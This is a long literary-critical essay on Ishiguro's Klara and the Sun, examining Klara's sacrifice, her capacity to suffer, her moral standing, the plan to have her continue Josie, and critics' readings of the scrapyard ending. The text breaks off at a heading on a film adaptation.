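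This works reasonably well as a parable about people, in which a society blocks out its own sunlight with smoke and only a product objects. It is less convincing about Klara herself, who doesn't think like an ecologist. When she sees a bull in a field on a trip with the Mother, she thinks there has been "some great error" in letting it stand in sunlight at all, yet she decides that some sheep are full of kindness. Shadurski suggests that the bull's horns remind her of the machine's funnels. She judges things by whether they frighten her, and both the bull and the machine do. She attacks the machine in exchange for Josie's cure, not for the sake of the planet, and after Josie recovers she doesn't look for other machines.

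### Whether Klara gives anything up

None of this would count as sacrifice if Klara had nothing to lose, or couldn't tell that she was losing it. Stenseke raises this possibility. He says altruism involves giving something up for another's benefit, but Klara is "self-sacrificial by nature" and seems hardly able to register an event as a loss to herself. This would apparently make her incapable of suffering and, in an odd sense, of genuine altruism. The University of Hong Kong's *Review of Klara and the Sun by Kazuo Ishiguro* similarly describes her altruism as something her design requires.

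Stenseke drops the claim about suffering a few pages later, when he goes through the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering: a being must be conscious, have a sense of itself as the one having the experience, take what it experiences as simply real, and find some experiences bad. He judges that Klara meets all four, though he finds the last one puzzling, and concludes that she can suffer. His examples include her sadness over Beggar Man and her fear of the bull. In the end, he holds that she can feel bad but can't put her own suffering ahead of other people's.

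That is much closer to the text. Klara says the bull brings "fear into my mind", and she cries out and stops walking. Before the first plea, she has a vision of Rosa, her friend from the shop, dismembered. At moments of strain her sight breaks up into separate boxes, as it does when she first sees the Cootings Machine. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on her saying she is upset. But it also happens when she studies a complicated expression on the Mother's face, so it may be a sign of strain in general, not only distress. She also tells the Mother, "The more I observe, the more feelings become available to me."

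A being can suffer without thinking of anything as a loss. A dog's pain is bad for the dog even though it has no view about what it has given up. So even if Klara never thought of anything she gave up as a loss, her fear would still matter.

But she does consider what she stands to lose. When the Mother asks her to continue Josie, Klara asks what will happen to the body she has now. Josie's father warns her that giving up the fluid could damage her mind, which the Manager praised and which gives her most of her pleasures. She hears the warning and accepts the risk. The best evidence is in the second plea, where she reminds the Sun of the fluid she has already given and says that she would give all of it. She is using her loss as a reason for him to help, which she couldn't do unless she valued the fluid and saw giving it up as a loss.

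She also recognises this kind of sacrifice in other people. Rick's mother, Helen, wants him to go away to college, although it would leave her alone in the house, and Klara tells her she is surprised that anyone would choose something that might lead to loneliness. Klara then does much the same thing. The Mother has promised to love her and will want her more than ever if Josie dies, whereas Josie, if she lives, will grow up and stop needing an AF. Ishiguro doesn't tell us how clearly Klara foresees this, but she works as hard as she can to save Josie.

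The remaining objection is that Klara deserves no more credit than a heater does for warming a room, because she only does what she most wants to do and her makers built that want into her. The first part of this fails in the same way as the objection to her consent, because it would also rule out human altruism. A father who gives his daughter a kidney also does what he most wants. We call him generous because he wants her to live and has other uses for the kidney, and Klara likewise wants Josie to live and has other uses for her mind.

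The second half is stronger. Her makers presumably fixed the aim, and she may never have been able to refuse it. That affects how much we should admire her and makes her makers responsible for much of what she gives up, but she gives up just as much. If a company designed a soldier who couldn't help throwing himself on grenades, we might hesitate to give him a medal, but he would still lose his life.

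Klara does seem to lack resentment. In the shop she watches two taxi drivers fight and tries to feel their anger, but she ends up laughing each time. Ungureanu and Maleeva list indignation, resentment and envy among the emotions she can't have, but they allow her care, fear and sadness. Her lack of resentment explains why Stenseke's first suggestion is tempting. People usually show that they mind a loss by complaining or blaming someone, and Klara never does. She can be afraid of losing part of her mind and still not think that anyone has treated her badly, so others have to notice if someone has. She has plenty to stand up for, and whether she ought to stand up for herself more is a question about self-respect.

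## Who counts Klara as a person, and the plan to make her Josie

Because Klara never complains, other people have to notice for themselves whether they owe her anything. Whether they notice depends on what they think she is, and they know much less about her than the reader does.

### The view from within and the view from outside

Stenseke bases his essay on this gap. The reader follows Klara's thoughts and sees her "from within". The other characters see her "from outside" and can judge her only by her behaviour, her role in the house and their relationships with her. He asks whether, on each view, Klara would have moral standing and whether she would be a moral agent, someone who can act on an idea of right and wrong.

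Stenseke thinks Klara is plainly both when seen from within. She generalises from what she observes, works out what follows, and guesses at explanations when she lacks information. She weighs the consequences of her actions for Josie, follows rules, and tries to become a better AF. She also has a point of view, and there is something it is like to be her, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Stenseke concludes that she should have rights and liberties and that people should treat her with respect.

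Stenseke imagines a critic who says that Klara's mind merely performs the functions of thinking and feeling, with no self underneath. He replies that this critic can still grant Klara standing because her mind performs those functions. He admits in a note that a tougher sceptic would deny that this is enough.

Some philosophers judge machines by their observable behavior. John Danaher holds that a robot has significant moral standing if it behaves roughly like other beings that have it. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders give three conditions for moral agency, none of which mentions consciousness: the agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside influence, and can change the rules that govern how its state changes. Klara easily passes both tests, but hardly anyone in the novel applies anything like them.

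Stenseke thinks a third version describes the characters better. It comes from Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who argue that moral standing arises in relationships. Gunkel thinks it is a mistake to decide what a robot is and then deduce how to treat it, because the relationship comes first. Josie confides in Klara because of their relationship, and Josie's attachment influences how her mother and Rick see Klara.

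Stenseke's main conclusion is that Klara's moral worth ultimately depends on the views of others, whatever happens inside her. This is clearly true as a claim about how people will treat her, because nobody in the novel can read her narration and she cannot enforce a right.

The view is much less plausible as a claim about what people owe her. Stenseke mentions slavery as a case in which the powerful decided who counted. We condemn the slaveholders because the people they enslaved had moral standing, whatever the slaveholders thought. If standing came from relationships, Klara would also have had very little in the shop, gained it when Josie grew fond of her, and lost it as Josie grew up. But she already has thoughts and wishes in the shop, before anyone has chosen her. Stenseke seems to recognize this difficulty, since he ends by saying that the family never gives Klara the status that the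 view from within suggests she deserves. If she deserves a status that nobody gives her, it can't depend on their giving it.

### Four conditions for suffering

The view from within is only as strong as the evidence that Klara's experiences can be good or bad for her. Stenseke tests this with Metzinger's four conditions, from a 2021 article calling for a worldwide halt to research aimed at creating artificial consciousness.

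The first is conscious experience, which Metzinger describes as "knowing that knowing currently takes place". Stenseke's evidence comes from the Yard, where Klara notices her memories merging as it happens. In one composite, an image of the Mother at a waterfall merges with one of a booth in a diner, and Klara can see the rough border between them, as if an impatient child had torn the pictures by hand. She can still put each memory in its proper place.

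Stenseke thinks Klara obviously meets the second condition, a sense of self. It would be hard to write a first-person narrator who lacked one.

It is harder to judge whether Klara meets Metzinger's condition of transparency, which means taking what one experiences as simply real. Stenseke says she meets this condition too, but his own example complicates that claim. When she sees the torn edges of a composite memory, she recognises that her mind has put it together. She doesn't have this distance from everything, and when she sees the bull she is simply afraid of it.

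The fourth condition, negative feeling, is the doubtful one. Stenseke observes that Klara seldom describes her states as pleasant or unpleasant, and several of his examples, such as her sadness over Beggar Man, are about other people. Even her account of the bull begins with its "signals of anger". A sceptic could read this as a threat assessment, which a device could make without feeling anything, but would still have to explain why she cries out and stops walking.

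Stenseke writes that "like a perfect slave," Klara "is unable to see herself as a victim." He thinks her suffering therefore arguably can't matter to her, although it can matter to Josie or the reader. But being frightened doesn't require her to have any idea of what others owe her.

Shang (2024), in *Robotic Narrative, Mindreading and Kazuo Ishiguro's Klara and the Sun*, denies that Klara truly feels anything. He argues that she imitates human feeling and interprets other people using what the Manager has told her. When Josie first laughs at the shop window, for example, Klara sees a face full of kindness. She wonders if Josie is lonely, but only because the Manager has warned her that such children often are. She also mistakes the Mother's anxious hope for exhaustion and doubt.

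These are good examples of Klara's limited understanding of other people's feelings, but someone who misjudges others' feelings can still have feelings of their own. Shang also finds it hard to keep to his own view, since he describes Klara as disheartened when the Mother assumes she has no feelings.

### How the other characters treat her

The people around Klara seldom ask whether she can suffer. Helen, Rick's mother, comes closest when she asks Klara whether to treat her like a vacuum cleaner. Stenseke notes that Helen half answers the question by asking Klara, since nobody asks a vacuum cleaner how to greet it.

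At first, the Mother doesn't see Klara as someone to consult. On a day trip to Morgan's Falls, a waterfall, she speaks to Klara as someone with "no feelings", and Klara replies, "I believe I have many feelings." According to The New Republic, the Mother says on the same trip that she misses Josie but doesn't feel so bad because Klara is there. She takes comfort from Klara's company even though she doubts that Klara feels anything.

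The Father is colder still when he meets Klara. Stenseke attributes this to his training as an engineer, which has taught him to see a robot as a system that manipulates variables. But once they are alone, the Father asks her, "Do you believe in the human heart?" He would hardly ask this if he thought she had no opinions.

Rick mistrusts Klara until he realises that they both want Josie to get well. He carries Klara to the barn twice, although he doesn't share her faith in the Sun. He later calls that faith "AF superstition", a phrase Parkes quotes.

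Capaldi has a higher opinion of AFs' minds than any other character, though he later wants to take Klara apart. He sees no difference in principle between robots and humans, and he tells the Father, "AFs have so much to teach us." Michael Grossberg, the founder of the Libertarian Futurist Society, quotes this line as one of a few moments when somebody nearly recognises what Klara is.

Josie is fond of Klara and tells her things she tells few other people. When Josie leaves for college, she says, "You've been just great, Klara." She means it kindly, but it is also how someone might thank a babysitter they no longer need.

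These attitudes don't match how well each person treats Klara. Capaldi is surest that she has a mind like ours, but he makes the most dangerous proposals. The Mother, who began by assuming that Klara felt nothing, protects her from the last of them. Grossberg says that no one, including Klara, fights for Klara's rights, and he thinks this is because nobody fully recognises her self-awareness. That may be part of the reason, but Capaldi shows that people can recognise a mind and still want to use it.

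### Capaldi's plan to continue Josie

The plan treats Klara as both a mind and a piece of equipment. According to Ungureanu and Maleeva, the Mother has already tried and failed to replace her dead daughter Sal with a copy. This time she wants more than a likeness. At Morgan's Falls she has Klara imitate Josie and begs her not to stop, while Klara sees the Mother's face in separate boxes, with cruel laughter in her eyes in one and sadness in the next. Klara thinks she is showing how carefully she has observed Josie, and doesn't yet know that the Mother is rehearsing the plan to replace Josie with her.

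Capaldi calls the body he has been building during Josie's portrait sittings "empty", and he wants Klara to "inhabit" it with everything she has learned about Josie. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, he asks Klara to "continue her for Chrissie", the Mother, rather than simply copy Josie's outward behaviour.

Klara completes a survey at Capaldi's studio while he and the Mother talk. He then offers it as scientific proof that Klara is well on her way to accessing "all of Josie's impulses and desires". The Mother still wonders whether Klara could really continue Josie for her, and he replies with his main argument.

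Capaldi tells the Mother that people of their generation are sentimental and want to believe that each person has something inside that is unique and can't be transferred. He says scientists have looked and found nothing of the kind, so there is nothing in Josie "beyond the Klaras of this world to continue". He concludes that the second Josie will be Josie herself, and that the Mother will have every right to love her in the same way.

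The argument has two gaps. First, the survey shows at most that Klara can predict what Josie would want, but a woman married for fifty years may be able to predict her husband's every wish without being him. Second, even if everything about Josie can be copied, it doesn't follow that the copy would be Josie. Suppose Klara had moved into the new body early and Josie had then recovered, as she does in the novel. There would be two girls in the house, and the Mother would have no trouble telling which was her daughter. The copy wouldn't become Josie merely because the original had died.

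The Father, who raises neither objection, compares Josie's heart to a house in which every room contains another room, so that Klara might never reach the last one. Yet he tells Klara that he hates Capaldi because he suspects Capaldi may be right. If he is, people have loved one another for centuries on "a mistaken premise", a superstition that lasted because they knew no better. The Father predicts that the Mother will never be able to accept the new Josie, even if she knows the science is against her. He thinks he might accept her, because he has a coldness the Mother lacks, and this frightens him.

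As Stenseke points out, the Father's warning to Klara could hold even if Capaldi is right, because a perfect continuation of Josie would still fail if the Mother couldn't believe in it. In *The Singularity of Love* (Skidmore College, 2023), the philosopher Peter Murray writes that the Mother has to think of Josie as dead and also as still there to love, a difficulty he thinks anyone who loves somebody may face. He holds that people we love can't be replaced, and that this is why loving them makes us vulnerable.

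*Exploring moral perception and mind uploading* (2023), an article from the University of Navarra, is less sympathetic to the Mother. It quotes her saying that there will be "no other way for me to survive", and concludes that she wants to preserve herself more than Josie and that her belief in the plan lasts only while she needs it. This seems too harsh on a woman who has already lost one child, but it does identify who would benefit. Josie would be dead, so the plan could only help the people who missed her, and Klara would bear the burden of helping them.

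### "Just fabric"

When they discuss the plan, only Klara asks what would happen to "all this", meaning herself. The Mother dismisses the question with her remark about fabric.

This answer may be true of Klara's body. Parkes notes that AFs are made of textiles and other non-human materials. But the Mother wouldn't be asking for Klara's help if Klara were only fabric, because Capaldi could supply the materials himself. He needs Klara for what she has learned and for her ability to think, so the plan would have to do something with her mind, whatever happened to the fabric.

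Capaldi never makes clear what that would be. When he asks Klara to inhabit the new body with everything she has learned, he seems to mean that she would survive the move and know who she was. She would then have to pretend to be Josie for the rest of her existence, even at home. The Mother would be living with Klara, who would be very fond of her but would only be impersonating her daughter.

Elsewhere he talks of Klara becoming Josie, learning her until there is "no difference between the first Josie and the second". If he means this literally, Klara would have to lose her own memories and wishes, because Josie doesn't have them. Josie never stood in a shop hoping that a girl would come back for her. There would then be no impersonator, but Klara would no longer exist, because the family would have used up her mind to replace Josie's.

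The plan assumes that Klara has no claim to go on living as herself. That fits badly with Capaldi's argument that an AF can carry everything that makes Josie the person she is. If he is right, an AF can be a person, and it would be strange if Klara became one only on taking Josie's name. Stenseke observes that the Mother would give the continued Josie the same moral standing she gives Josie now. Klara ends up in the utility room, but the same artificial mind would have had a daughter's place in the house under Josie's name.

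Klara's agreement makes the plan less like theft. She prefers to save Josie and works hard to do so, but years later she tells the Manager that she would have done her utmost to replace Josie if it had become necessary. Shang therefore overstates her reluctance in describing her as refusing the role. According to the Navarra article, a machine capable of truly replacing a human would probably resist doing so, because it would come to value its own existence. Klara values hers enough to ask what would happen to it, but she doesn't treat the answer as a reason to refuse. Her agreement doesn't excuse the Mother for dismissing the question, since anyone who asks another person to give up her life should at least be able to say what that means.

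### Whether the new Josie would be Klara

In *The Ethics and Character of Creating Personhood* (Blog of the APA, 2024), the philosopher Leigh Duffy considers who would be living in the new body. She uses the work of Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who wrote *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit thought philosophers had spent too long on what makes some future person the same person as me. He preferred to ask what makes it rational for me to care about a future person as I care about myself.

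Parfit's answer is relation R, which consists of psychological links. A woman is connected to the person she was yesterday because she remembers yesterday's events, carries out yesterday's plans and still has most of the same beliefs. She may remember nothing of being four, but she is continuous with that child through a chain of overlapping connections. Relation R is connectedness or continuity with the right sort of cause, and Duffy says that on the wide view Parfit adopts, any cause will do. There is no soul or further self beyond these links, which can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

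This seems to support Capaldi, who also denies that there is anything further. Duffy grants that on a wide reading of relation R, the continued Josie "could very well be Josie". But she concludes that the continued Josie would really be Klara.

She argues in part that Klara's psychological links continue unbroken from the shop to the end of the book. Klara also cares about her future self: she worries whether she can survive the trip to the barn, what losing the fluid will do to her, and what will become of "all this". Josie, by contrast, has no good reason to care about the being who would take her place, and her parents wouldn't fully love it as they love her.

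The argument from psychological links is the best of these. Klara knows a great deal about Josie, but knowing about a childhood is different from remembering it. Unless Capaldi has some method he never mentions, the mind in the new body would remember watching Josie rather than being her. It would also remember being Klara, unless someone removed those memories.

The argument from caring is weaker. Parfit asks what it is rational to care about, and people often fail to care about their future selves. A smoker who never thinks about being seventy will still be the person who has the cough at that age. Josie doesn't know about the plan. If relation R did link her to the new Josie, she would have a reason to care whether she knew it or not, so we can't use her lack of a reason to show that the link is missing.

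Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree also implies that the better Klara does the job, the more of herself she stands to lose. A clumsy impersonation would leave most of her intact, but if she came to think and feel entirely as Josie did, the result would be very like her death. Duffy doesn't draw this out, but does say that if the makers really believed Klara could become a thinking, feeling Josie, their project was immoral from the start.

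### What Klara decides was special

Years later, Klara tells the Manager in the Yard that she now believes the plan would have failed however accurately she imitated Josie, because she could never have reached what the Mother, Rick, the housekeeper and the Father felt for Josie. She says Capaldi found nothing inside Josie that couldn't be continued because he was "searching in the wrong place". Klara believes there was something very special, "but it wasn't inside Josie. It was inside those ..."

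Stenseke calls this conclusion clichéd, though it suits his argument because it implies that what Josie is depends partly on what she is to other people. Shang reads Klara as admitting that other people's love forms part of a human mind and that no machine can reach it. The Navarra article compares Klara's view with that of the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that people become themselves through their relationships, especially loving ones. Ungureanu and Maleeva disagree with the critic Laura Colombino, who reads Klara's statement as Ishiguro's own answer. They argue that the novel leaves open what makes someone singular, and that beings other than humans may be singular too.

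Their caution seems wise. Klara's view is that what makes someone special lies in the people who love them. If that is true in general, someone whom few people love, like Klara, has little that makes them special. Josie is fond of Klara for some years, and the Manager remembers her warmly. The Mother promises to love her, but only as Josie. By the time Klara sits in the Yard, her absence leaves no gap in anyone's life. Duffy notices this problem when she applies the Father's way of thinking to Klara and finds that what would make her Klara depends on how others care for her, which varies a great deal.

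The best response is to separate being irreplaceable from having moral standing. Klara's view explains well why the plan would have failed. The Mother loves one particular girl, and nobody else can take over their shared history by learning it. But an unloved child in an orphanage is irreplaceable to nobody, and people can still wrong her. She has standing because things can go well or badly for her, and the same is true of Klara if she feels what she seems to feel. So Klara's view doesn't imply that people may throw away someone nobody loves, and she never says it does.

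When Klara lists the people who held what was special about Josie, she names everyone in the household, as well as Josie's father and the boy next door. She leaves herself out, although she gave up part of her mind for Josie and offered the rest. By her own reasoning, some of what made Josie special was in Klara too. Perhaps she is being modest, or has absorbed the family's view of her so fully that it doesn't occur to her to include herself.

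### From Klara to real machines

All of this assumes that Klara has a mind, as readers can after three hundred pages of her narration. City Journal's *Art and Artificial Intelligence* cites Philip Roth's remark that fiction creates consciousness rather than a world. A novelist could create a consciousness for a teapot just as easily.

Readers can check Helen's guess at her front door against Klara's narration, but people who study real AI have no such narrator. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, accept that scientists will keep improving tests of what AI systems can do. They argue that no test can establish by itself that a system experiences anything, because someone has to decide whether the quality it measures amounts to consciousness, and others can always contest that decision.

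Duffy agrees that we lack the reader's privilege, but she argues that we should still err on the side of caution with something like Klara. She says the novel shows that a conscious AI is possible as far as we know, and that we treat other humans kindly even though we can't be certain they are conscious either.

The novel gives that argument little support. It shows that we can imagine a conscious machine, but people can also imagine a conscious teapot without feeling obliged to treat real teapots with care. The comparison with other humans is also weaker than it looks. Stenseke explains that we are so confident other people are conscious because each of us knows one mind from the inside, and other people have the same kind of body and behave in similar ways. A robot may behave like us without having the same kind of body. There may be good reasons for caution about real machines, but they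 have to come from facts about those machines.

Frank Pasquale, one of the two critics of consciousness tests, grants in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024) that fantasies of kindly, sentient machines have inspired fascinating fiction. But he worries that once these fantasies influence the law, they could shield the companies behind real AI from responsibility for the harm it does. He compares robot rights to corporate rights, which have increased the power of capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters.

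This argument is about today's machines and their owners, so it doesn't show that people may do as they like with a being who has Klara's mind. But the novel contains a small example of what Pasquale fears. Late in the book, when the public has turned against AFs because it can't follow how they think, Capaldi comes to the house to defend them and to ask Klara's permission to open her up. He complains of "this backlash, this prejudice" and says they have to fight back. Parkes points out that Capaldi has borrowed the language of social justice to save his own trade.

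## The final scene in the Yard and how it has been read

By the time Capaldi comes to the house to defend AFs, Klara has little left to do there. She has spent most of the novel trying to make Josie well, and now that Josie is well, Josie no longer needs an AF.

### From the bedroom to the Utility Room

Ishiguro covers these years in a few pages. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, Josie "grew not only stronger, but from a child into an adult". The housekeeper leaves for California. Rick buys a used car, which he calls the Wreck, and visits less often as Josie gets ready for college. According to SuperSummary, he asks Klara in their last conversation about the deal she made in the barn, and she replies that she doesn't dare speak about it "even today". But he settles one of her worries by telling her that his and Josie's love for each other was real and will last, even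 if they live apart, so Klara didn't mislead the Sun.

Then other young women start coming to stay, and there isn't enough space in Josie's bedroom. As Klara tells it, she works out for herself that she is in the way. "I understood that my presence wasn't appropriate as it once had been," she says in a line quoted by The New Republic. She moves to the Utility Room, a small storage space with one high window.

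Josie, who once promised Klara that she would never have to live in a cupboard, finds her in one and builds a platform out of trunks and boxes so that Klara can watch the Sun. This is thoughtful, because Josie has remembered what Klara likes best and gone to some trouble over it. But Josie has also seen where Klara now lives, and she does nothing about it beyond improving the view.

Capaldi then visits, and the Mother loses her temper before he can finish explaining why he wants to take Klara apart. "Klara deserves better," she tells him. She wants Klara to have "her slow fade". SuperSummary takes this as proof that the Mother, who once dismissed Klara's feelings, has come to love her. That is plausible, since the Mother gains nothing by refusing.

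Still, the slow fade is less kind than it sounds. The New York Review of Books observes that the Mother considers it the humane alternative to switching Klara off or handing her to Capaldi, but that Klara has to live through it. A family that won't let a surgeon experiment on a dying grandmother has done the right thing, but it would be odd if they then left her by the side of the road. Similarly, the Mother protects Klara from Capaldi but, as far as we can tell, doesn't give much thought to what the Yard will be like for her.

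On her last day at home, Josie tells Klara that she is nervous about college. She had hoped Rick would come to say goodbye, but he is away. Klara is therefore still doing her job of listening to Josie's worries on the day it ends. Then Josie says that Klara may not be there when she gets back, thanks her for having been "just great", and leaves in her mother's car. The New Republic calls this goodbye glib but also the most that any child could offer. It is sadder if one remembers that, before the Mother bought Klara, Josie wanted to be sure Klara would come willingly. Josie now knows that Klara will soon have to go somewhere else, and she doesn't ask what Klara thinks about that.

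### The meeting with the Manager

Ishiguro leaves out the journey to the Yard. When we next see Klara, she is sitting on what she calls "this hard ground" among broken machines, and she can't walk. Her mind still works, and she passes the time going through her memories, though they have begun to run together. A yardman, whom she describes as kind, offers to move her nearer to some other AFs, but she tells him she is content with her "special spot".

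SuperSummary concludes that Klara never feels loneliness. She never says she does, but other AFs once meant more to her than this refusal suggests. When she first arrived at Josie's house, she found their absence strange because she was used to comparing her observations with theirs. She may have learned to do without other AFs after years of living apart from them.

One day the Manager, now retired, appears in the Yard, where she sometimes walks around looking for AFs she once sold and picking up "little souvenirs". She tells Klara that she had been hoping to find her there, and that she was one of the finest AFs she ever had. The New York Review of Books describes the scene as hovering between hallucination and miraculous coincidence. The meeting isn't much of a coincidence, since the Manager makes a habit of coming. It is probably not a hallucination either, because she tells Klara something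 Klara had no way of knowing, that Rosa, her friend from the shop, didn't do well with the family that bought her.

Klara tells the Manager that her family treated her well and that she "gave good service and prevented Josie from becoming lonely". She also explains why she thinks she could never have become Josie, but the Manager doesn't seem to follow. She then says the Sun "was always kind to me from the start" and was once "particularly kind" when she was with Josie. According to LitCharts, the Manager replies that she always knew the Sun would be good to Klara. The reply is gracious, though it may only be politeness to an old machine.

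As the Manager leaves, Klara notices that she limps. Years before, Klara was sold because she had noticed the weakness in Josie's left hip, and she still pays that kind of attention now that nobody has any use for it. The Manager stops, and Klara thinks she may be about to look back, but she is only gazing at something in the distance. The novel ends as she walks on.

### What Klara leaves out

Klara's account of her life is warm and rather short. She says that she had good owners and did her job, that Josie wasn't lonely, and that the Sun was kind. She no longer expects the Sun to punish anyone over Rick and Josie. She also says, "I have my memories to go through and place in the right order," a line that Radhika Jones picked out in The New York Times as typical of Ishiguro.

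Klara doesn't say who decided to send her to the Yard or whether anyone from the family came with her, and she mentions no visit or message from Josie since. She also doesn't say that she misses Josie or would rather have stayed in the Utility Room, where there was at least a household on the other side of the door.

Even Klara's best-known statement of contentment covers less than readers tend to assume. When the yardman asks whether she would like to sit somewhere else in the dump, she tells him that she is happy where she is, which only expresses a preference between two places in the Yard. Nobody asks whether she is happy to be in the Yard at all, though she might well say that she is.

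The reader sees an injustice here partly because of how Klara judges her life. "Good service" is how shopkeepers talk about their products. By that standard, an AF has had a good life if the customer was satisfied, regardless of what the customer owed it in return. Klara learned to judge herself this way before she met Josie, and she still does so when she talks to the woman who taught her.

Readers judge the scene by a different standard. Most people have had someone look after them, as a child or when they were ill, and would be ashamed to leave that person on a rubbish heap. Ishiguro doesn't need to state this principle because he can rely on readers to hold it already. When Klara describes the hard ground in the same mild tone in which she described the sunset, readers feel the anger she doesn't express. The story also encourages this reaction, because the Mother has said that Klara deserves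 something, and it is natural to wonder whether the Yard was what she deserved.

Part of the charge against Josie is weaker than it looks, because Klara has kept secret both her bargain with the Sun and what she gave up for it. When Josie says goodbye, she thanks Klara for being good company, but she can't thank her for the bargain or the sacrifice because she doesn't know about them.

The inference also assumes, without showing, that leaving Klara in the Yard either harms or insults her. Her calm makes the harm hard to establish. A neglected human servant would be cold, hungry and lonely, but Klara doesn't complain of any discomfort, and out in the open she has as much sunlight as she could want.

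### Earned, ironic, consoling or sentimental

The novelist Aimee Bender, in *A Very Particular Risk*, believes that Klara is content and has every right to be. Klara has saved a life, or may have, and Bender quotes the Talmudic saying that whoever saves a life is as if he saved an entire world. She argues that Josie's self-absorbed dismissal of Klara therefore doesn't matter. She compares Klara to an old horse in a pasture, looking back on the defining moment of her existence.

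Bender bases her case on Klara's second visit to the barn. She considers Klara's earlier prayers childish and superstitious, but she finds that the writing itself changes in this one. Klara has visions, jumps between memories, and seems to go beyond what a robot's mind can do. When sunlight then floods the bedroom, the other characters see it too. Bender concludes only that something seems to have heard Klara, not that the Sun is a god. She compares the novel with Jane Campion's film *The Piano*, whose heroine throws herself into the sea and then, to her own surprise, chooses to live. A critic had complained that this ending was too happy, but Bender thought the happiness was the biggest risk Campion took.

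This is a good account of why Klara herself might be content, but a less good judgment of the people around her. A lifeguard's rescue of a child is worth just as much if the parents never say thank you, but they should still say it. The horse is also better off than Klara in some ways, because someone has to keep feeding it.

Paul Kincaid, reviewing the book for the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, disagrees and calls the ending "feeble, unearned". He reads Ishiguro's novels as tragedies of learning, in which someone dazzled by a sunny world finds out what lies in its shadows. Klara's story seems to him to be heading for disaster until Ishiguro loses his nerve and lets it end in sunshine. The characters, he writes, go through "the tragedy of learning without actually learning of tragedy". Ian Mond, writing in Locus, another science fiction magazine, similarly finds the ending "overly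 sentimental and cloying" after so much bleakness and feels that the climax undermines the strongest parts of the book.

These criticisms apply much better to Josie's recovery than to the Yard. A dying girl gets better because the sun comes out, and readers who find that too convenient have a point. But it would be strange to call the Yard scene sentimental when it leaves the heroine immobile in a dump as the last person who remembers her fondly walks away. Ishiguro gives Josie a happy ending that comes partly through Klara's sacrifice. Kincaid is right that Klara doesn't learn of tragedy, though that may be because the tragedy is her own and she alone doesn't see it.

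Eileen Ying takes roughly this view in *Family Matters* (2021). She thinks the novel's cruelty is mostly gentle, as when Klara and the Manager agree that Klara was lucky to have had "a successful home". She finds this moment unsettling and deflating, and suspects that Ishiguro intended this. In this reading, the irony targets the people who threw Klara away, because her gratitude makes them look worse than an accusation would.

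The New York Review of Books extends the irony to all of Ishiguro's work, in which "no one ever revolts". Ishiguro has said that he never wanted revolution as a young man, but the reviewer thinks we should still find his characters' obedience tragic. A robot uprising would be less frightening than a robot that never thinks of rebelling. Klara isn't quite as passive as this implies, since she snubs a customer and wrecks a machine, but it never occurs to her to do anything like that for her own sake.

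L. M. Davenport, in The Cincinnati Review's column *What We're Reading*, agrees that Klara can't understand how badly people have treated her, but blames Ishiguro for it. Davenport thinks he invites us to pity Klara as a spectacle, when he should have let us identify with her as a person. Davenport cites Klara's admission that, however hard she tried to continue Josie, something "beyond my reach" would have remained, and takes it to mean that Klara considers herself inferior to humans because she has absorbed their low opinion of her. The rest of the speech doesn't support this. Klara is talking about the love that other people felt for Josie, which a human impostor couldn't have reached either. But the broader suspicion, that Ishiguro finds Klara's humility a little too beautiful, is harder to dismiss.

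The New Republic's review compares the novel to Shel Silverstein's picture book *The Giving Tree*, which can also bear both interpretations. A tree gives a boy her apples, then her branches, then her trunk. When she is a stump, he sits on her, "and the tree was happy." Some readers find this a lovely picture of how parents should be, while others find it a horrifying picture of what children do to them. The reviewer takes Klara as a metaphor for parenthood, so the scrapyard represents the obsolescence every parent can expect. The metaphor is apt, except that parents who end up alone can at least resent it.

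A religious reader can explain Klara's calm without praising or condemning the family. The reviewer in *Artificial Friends and Real Artificers*, an essay in the Christian magazine Salvo, thinks Klara has found company in someone more real than the people around her. This explains the last conversation well, since Klara speaks more warmly of the Sun's kindness than of anyone else's. It may also explain why she doesn't want to move. If the Sun is with her wherever she sits, she isn't alone. Her comfort could be real even if no one is there.

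In the same essay, however, the reviewer writes that Klara cures other people's loneliness without suffering any pain herself, so they can accept the cure without guilt. The reviewer calls her a little inhuman, "just enough to keep people from owing her anything". The claim about pain is wrong, since Klara is afraid of several things and says so. But the remark describes very well how her contentment helps the family, who can drive home from the Yard with a clear conscience because she didn't mind.

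These readings are largely compatible. The irony that Ying describes only works if Klara means what she says. If she were secretly bitter, the scene would be a simple story of grievance, with nothing for the reader to add. So the most convincing interpretation is that Klara is sincerely content, partly because of her faith, and that Ishiguro wants her contentment to make us uneasy.

### Stevens on the pier

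*The Remains of the Day* ends with a similar conversation. Stevens, the butler, is sitting on a seaside pier when he gets talking to a stranger who turns out to have been a butler too. They discuss the profession, rather as Klara and the Manager do. Then Stevens breaks down. He gave his best to Lord Darlington, who sympathised with the Nazis, and he realises that he can't even claim to have made his own mistakes.

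Ishiguro told the German broadcaster DW that Stevens goes on "a very important journey", from believing in one set of values to seeing that they were wrong. In the Yard, Klara still judges her life by the values she had in the shop, and concludes that she has lived up to them.

Klara also has less to regret than Stevens. His employer, Lord Darlington, disgraced himself, whereas Josie is alive and at college. Stevens learns too late that he could have married the housekeeper he loved. Nobody ever offered Klara another life, except perhaps the family of the girl with the spiky hair. People usually regret a choice by comparing it with a better one, and Klara would have trouble thinking of a better one that was open to her, though the reader can imagine a world in which she was never for sale.

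Ishiguro hasn't explained the scene in the Yard in detail, though he has compared Klara to old people whose families have finished with them. In an NPR interview with Ari Shapiro that Iowa Public Radio carried, he described how his novels have changed. As a younger man, he wrote about people who meant well but lacked perspective, and discovered late that they had wasted their lives. Since *Never Let Me Go*, he has written about people who can't escape "quite a cruel fate" but try to be decent to one another within it. He thinks this makes his books more optimistic about human nature, though their worlds have become darker.

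By this account, we shouldn't expect Klara to have an awakening like Stevens's, because she hasn't deceived herself about her life as he has. Ishiguro also calls such fates cruel, which counts against the reading that he sees nothing wrong with the Yard. His optimism is about how people behave, and it fits Klara better than her owners, who are decent to her while she is in the house but absent afterwards.

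He also said that he has long thought of nearly everyone as a kind of butler, trying to do a job well inside a system they can't fully see. That helps explain why Klara's summary of her life is so moving. Plenty of people would be glad to say, at the end of their lives, that they gave good service and kept someone from being lonely, though most would hope not to be left in a scrapyard, as Klara is.

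### Waititi's film

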